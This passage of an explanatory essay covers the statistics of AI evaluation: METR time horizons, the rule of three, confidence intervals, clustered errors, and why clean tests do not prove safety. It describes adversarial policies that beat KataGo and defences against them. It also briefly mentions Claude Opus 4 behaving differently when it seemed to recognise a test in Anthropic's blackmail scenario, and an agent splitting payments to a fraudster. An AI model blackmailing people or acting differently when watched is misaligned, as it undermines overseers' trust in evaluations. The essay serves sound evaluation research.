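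A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

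The same two numbers, h and b, determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. METR (2026) pointed out in January that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved at long tasks. Success on long tasks makes the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this flat part of the curve, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

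#### Recent figures

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few very long tasks and the model solved most of them.

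In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

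In November, METR released a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

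The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

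Horizons also depend on the class of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade, and the people it timed had not worked on the project before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons on METR's scale with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. The estimates were converted from other benchmark scores, not taken from METR's tests of those models, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

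#### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

For many jobs, even 80% is far too low. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks has only an 11% chance of completing ten in a row, compared with 90% for an agent that succeeds on 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and most of them would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

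## How close to "all" a finite test can get

A sample can support the claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a system succeeds on at least a given share of a wider class, but it can't prove that the system succeeds on all of it. A short calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a claim of 99% success.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share ε of a class, and testers draw n tasks from the class at random. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

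(1 − ε)^n

Testers who see no failures can then ask how large ε could be before such a clean run would be surprising. They usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − ε)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

ε ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. "95% confident" means that if the rate were higher, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is that low also depends on what was likely before the test, so it may not be 95%.

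| Success rate to support | Trials needed without a failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

After n independent trials with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound never reaches zero, and each extra nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials. Supporting a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

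The rule also gives an upper limit on the success rate of a system that fails every trial. Four of the five models in FrontierMath Erdős solved none of the 68 conjectures. If those were 68 independent random trials, a model with a true success rate of 4.3% would still have a 5% chance of solving none. A score of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, higher than the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored.

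### An interval for two successes in 68

GPT-6 Astra's two successes also leave a wide range of rates possible. The usual 95% interval runs from a rate L, at which two or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, to a rate U, at which two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

1 − (1 − L)^68 − 68L(1 − L)^67 = 0.025

(1 − U)^68 + 68U(1 − U)^67 + 2,278U²(1 − U)^66 = 0.025

The solutions are about 0.4% and 10.2%, so the upper end is more than 25 times the lower one.

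Reports on language models often use a simpler formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score. It suits tests with many questions and scores well away from 0% and 100%. But for two successes in 68, it gives a range from −1.1% to 7.0%, and for none in 68, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean that 68 failures prove the model can never succeed.

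But even the correct interval, 0.4% to 10.2%, applies to a larger class of problems only if the 68 conjectures were drawn from that class at random. Bloom picked them by hand, so the interval is not an estimate for the 652 problems he chose from, or for open problems in general.

The interval also describes the 68 conjectures poorly. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its completed attempts and the other in all four, each time for under $300. Its other three solutions cost more than that. A second run on the same list with the same budget would probably solve the same two conjectures, so the score would vary much less than the interval suggests. The repeated successes are also better evidence that GPT-6 Astra is ahead of the other models than a score of 2 against 0, which could easily be luck.

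### Intervals that are too narrow

#### Related questions

The formulas above treat every question as independent. But many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends allowing for this with clustered standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score). The table shows his results for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column, calculated from his figures, is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

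| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

If every group has m questions and the correlation between two answers in a group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

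√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For MGSM, m is 10 and the factor is 1.88, so ρ is about 0.28. A model that solves a problem in one language is more likely to solve it in another, but it is far from certain to do so.

The same problem affects the rule of three. Suppose testers write 300 prompts, reword each one ten times and see no failures in 3,000 trials. If the rewordings make no difference to the model, they have only 300 independent trials, which support a success rate of at least 99%, rather than 99.9%.

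Some tasks in FrontierMath Erdős are also related. Besides the seven conjectures on Sidon sets, three of the 68 are about the number of colours needed for a plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. That number is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three solutions to a model's score.

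#### Test items treated as the whole class

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose a researcher shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to hundreds of people, who recognise the nouns faster. The usual analysis of the time allowed for differences between people but not between words. It could show that other people would also recognise these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but the researcher would conclude that people recognise nouns in general faster than verbs. With 20 other nouns, the difference might disappear. Tal Yarkoni has since argued that psychologists make the same mistake with tasks, instructions and other features of an experiment that they hold fixed.

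AI evaluators make this mistake if they run the same questions many times and report only the variation between runs. Miller separates the two sources of error. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

(V + W/K) / n

where V measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and W measures how much its answers to one question vary. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For 100 questions and ten attempts at each, the 95% interval is about ±6.2 percentage points. An evaluator who leaves out V gets ±2.5. With unlimited attempts, the second figure would shrink to zero, but the first would stay at ±5.7, because the evaluator would still have only 100 questions.

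The narrow interval is correct for a claim about those 100 questions, but evaluators need the wide one for a claim about the skill the questions are supposed to test. The claim about the skill also requires the questions to resemble a random sample. Miller assumes that they come from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which evaluators can't check with a formula.

Two runs of one model can also differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations.

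### Average performance and the worst case

A random sample estimates average performance, but a system can have an excellent average and still fail almost every time in one situation. Suppose a program plays a game against 10,000 opponents. It always beats 9,999 of them and beats the last one 3% of the time. Its average win rate is 99.99%. Testers who pick 3,000 opponents at random have a 70% chance of missing the one it usually fails to beat, but someone who wants to beat the program will look for that opponent.

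*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared the effects of random and adversarial removal of legal moves on programs that had learned simple games by playing against themselves. In versions of a small poker game, a well-chosen removal did 2.2 times as much damage as a random one when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Random testing therefore underestimated the worst case by more in the larger game.

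#### Attacks on Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programs have played it better than any human since the 2010s, by the usual measure of results against strong opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

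The best adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

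The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo, so a ranking of players by strength could not have predicted its success. Human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several top programs.

#### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

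| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
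| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

After the first defence, the original adversary no longer won any games against the program, so testers who used only that known attack would have reported a perfect record. But after more training against the defended program, the adversary won 92% of games.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program from the nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move, the adversary that had won 81% of games won only 4%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and they think training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But they expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside Go, where systems face a wider range of inputs and are often not as far ahead of people.

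#### Results from 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. According to *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026), a Korean sports report, Shin began each game with two extra stones on the board and had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report calls him the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo with that handicap since AI became much stronger.

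The claim became broader as it spread. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, and the article calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers behind the attack, had already beaten KataGo in 2022. Pelrine's win is evidence about KataGo's worst case rather than its ordinary strength, which Shin's match tested. Shin needed two extra stones, which suggests that KataGo is still ahead of the best human.

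The weakness may remain. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, told livestream viewers that people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool. He added that the method works even if the program starts with nine extra stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is a player's claim, not a measured win rate, but it fits the earlier research.

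Whether to call such a program superhuman depends on which opponents count, since KataGo may well beat every human who plays normally but does not beat every human. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that he had "definitely wrestled with" the question.

### When "all" can be proved

Testers can prove a universal claim about a finite class by checking every case. Sampling most of the class is not enough. If only one case in a list of 1,000 fails, a random sample of 950 has a 5% chance of missing it.

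If a bank's loan program takes three answers, each with ten options, and always gives the same output for the same input, the bank can test it completely by running all 1,000 combinations. Nobody can test a chatbot this way, because 100,000 possible tokens allow 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time.

Go shows how far exhaustive checking can reach. "Black can win" means that Black has a first move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a second move, and so on:

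∃b₁ ∀w₁ ∃b₂ ∀w₂ … Black wins

A proof needs only one good move for Black at each turn but must answer every legal reply by White. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that does this for a 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best method took over five hours. The largest boards it solved have 30 points. A full-size board has 361 points and about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

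These proofs hold only for the exact rules the researchers specified. On a board of 4 by 7 points, Black can win by 28 points under one rule about repeated positions, but by only 12 under a stricter one. A proof that Black can win also doesn't show that KataGo would find the winning moves. To prove a universal claim about KataGo, researchers would have to hold its choice fixed at every turn and check every possible reply.

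A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the five-unit network for x² shows. On a straight piece of width h, the largest error is h²/4. Each of the network's five pieces is 0.2 wide, so the error is at most 0.01 at every point between 0 and 1, including points nobody has tested.

To prove that a large language model has some property, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of that property, and nobody has one for "never gives harmful advice". They can more easily prove something about a simple program around the model. If every payment by an AI agent has to pass through a short program that rejects amounts over $1,000, engineers can prove that no single payment will exceed the limit, whatever the model does. But the agent could still make ten payments of $900 to a fraudster. The proof also assumes that the agent can't bypass the program. Even the proof checking in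 FrontierMath Erdős assumes that the core of Lean, the Comparator program and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs can be trusted.

### "The tests found nothing, so the model is safe"

A test in which no harmful behaviour occurred does not show that none will occur. Suppose a company's testers run 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from the kind the model will have with customers, and find no harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such conversations will be harmful. If the model has a million conversations a day, that still allows for up to 1,000 harmful ones a day. To support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about three million trials with no harmful behaviour.

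This calculation also assumes that customers will use the model in the same way as the people in the sample. Some customers will search for inputs that break the model, as the researchers did with KataGo, and a random sample of ordinary conversations contains few such inputs. The model may also behave differently when it seems to recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Testers looking for a dangerous ability can also miss it if their elicitation is poor.

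A clean test is still evidence that a model lacks a fault. The evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to find the fault, so it is much stronger for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain fault, and the fault would show up in 1% of conversations. After 300 clean trials, the probability of the fault drops to about 5%. If the fault would show up in only one conversation in 10,000, the same 300 trials reduce the probability from 50% to about 49%.

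Safety researchers disagree about how much evaluators should try to prove a negative. Some think that "no set-up exists in which this model does X" is too high a standard, and that a single demonstration of dangerous behaviour is easier to produce and can be enough to change policy. Others reply that people will be reassured by a clean result whatever the testers write, especially when a model's release depends on passing, so evaluators need methods that can support some upper limit on the risk. Both sides can accept that tests are worth running, because finding a fault lets engineers fix it before release, and the Go defences show that even an incomplete fix can make an attack harder.

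For worst-case claims, testers can report how hard they searched. Others can check a claim such as "Specialists spent 500 hours trying to make the model explain how to build a weapon, and none succeeded" by searching for longer or with new methods. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing needed to train a successful adversary. An adversary beat the KataGo version from the nine rounds after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version.
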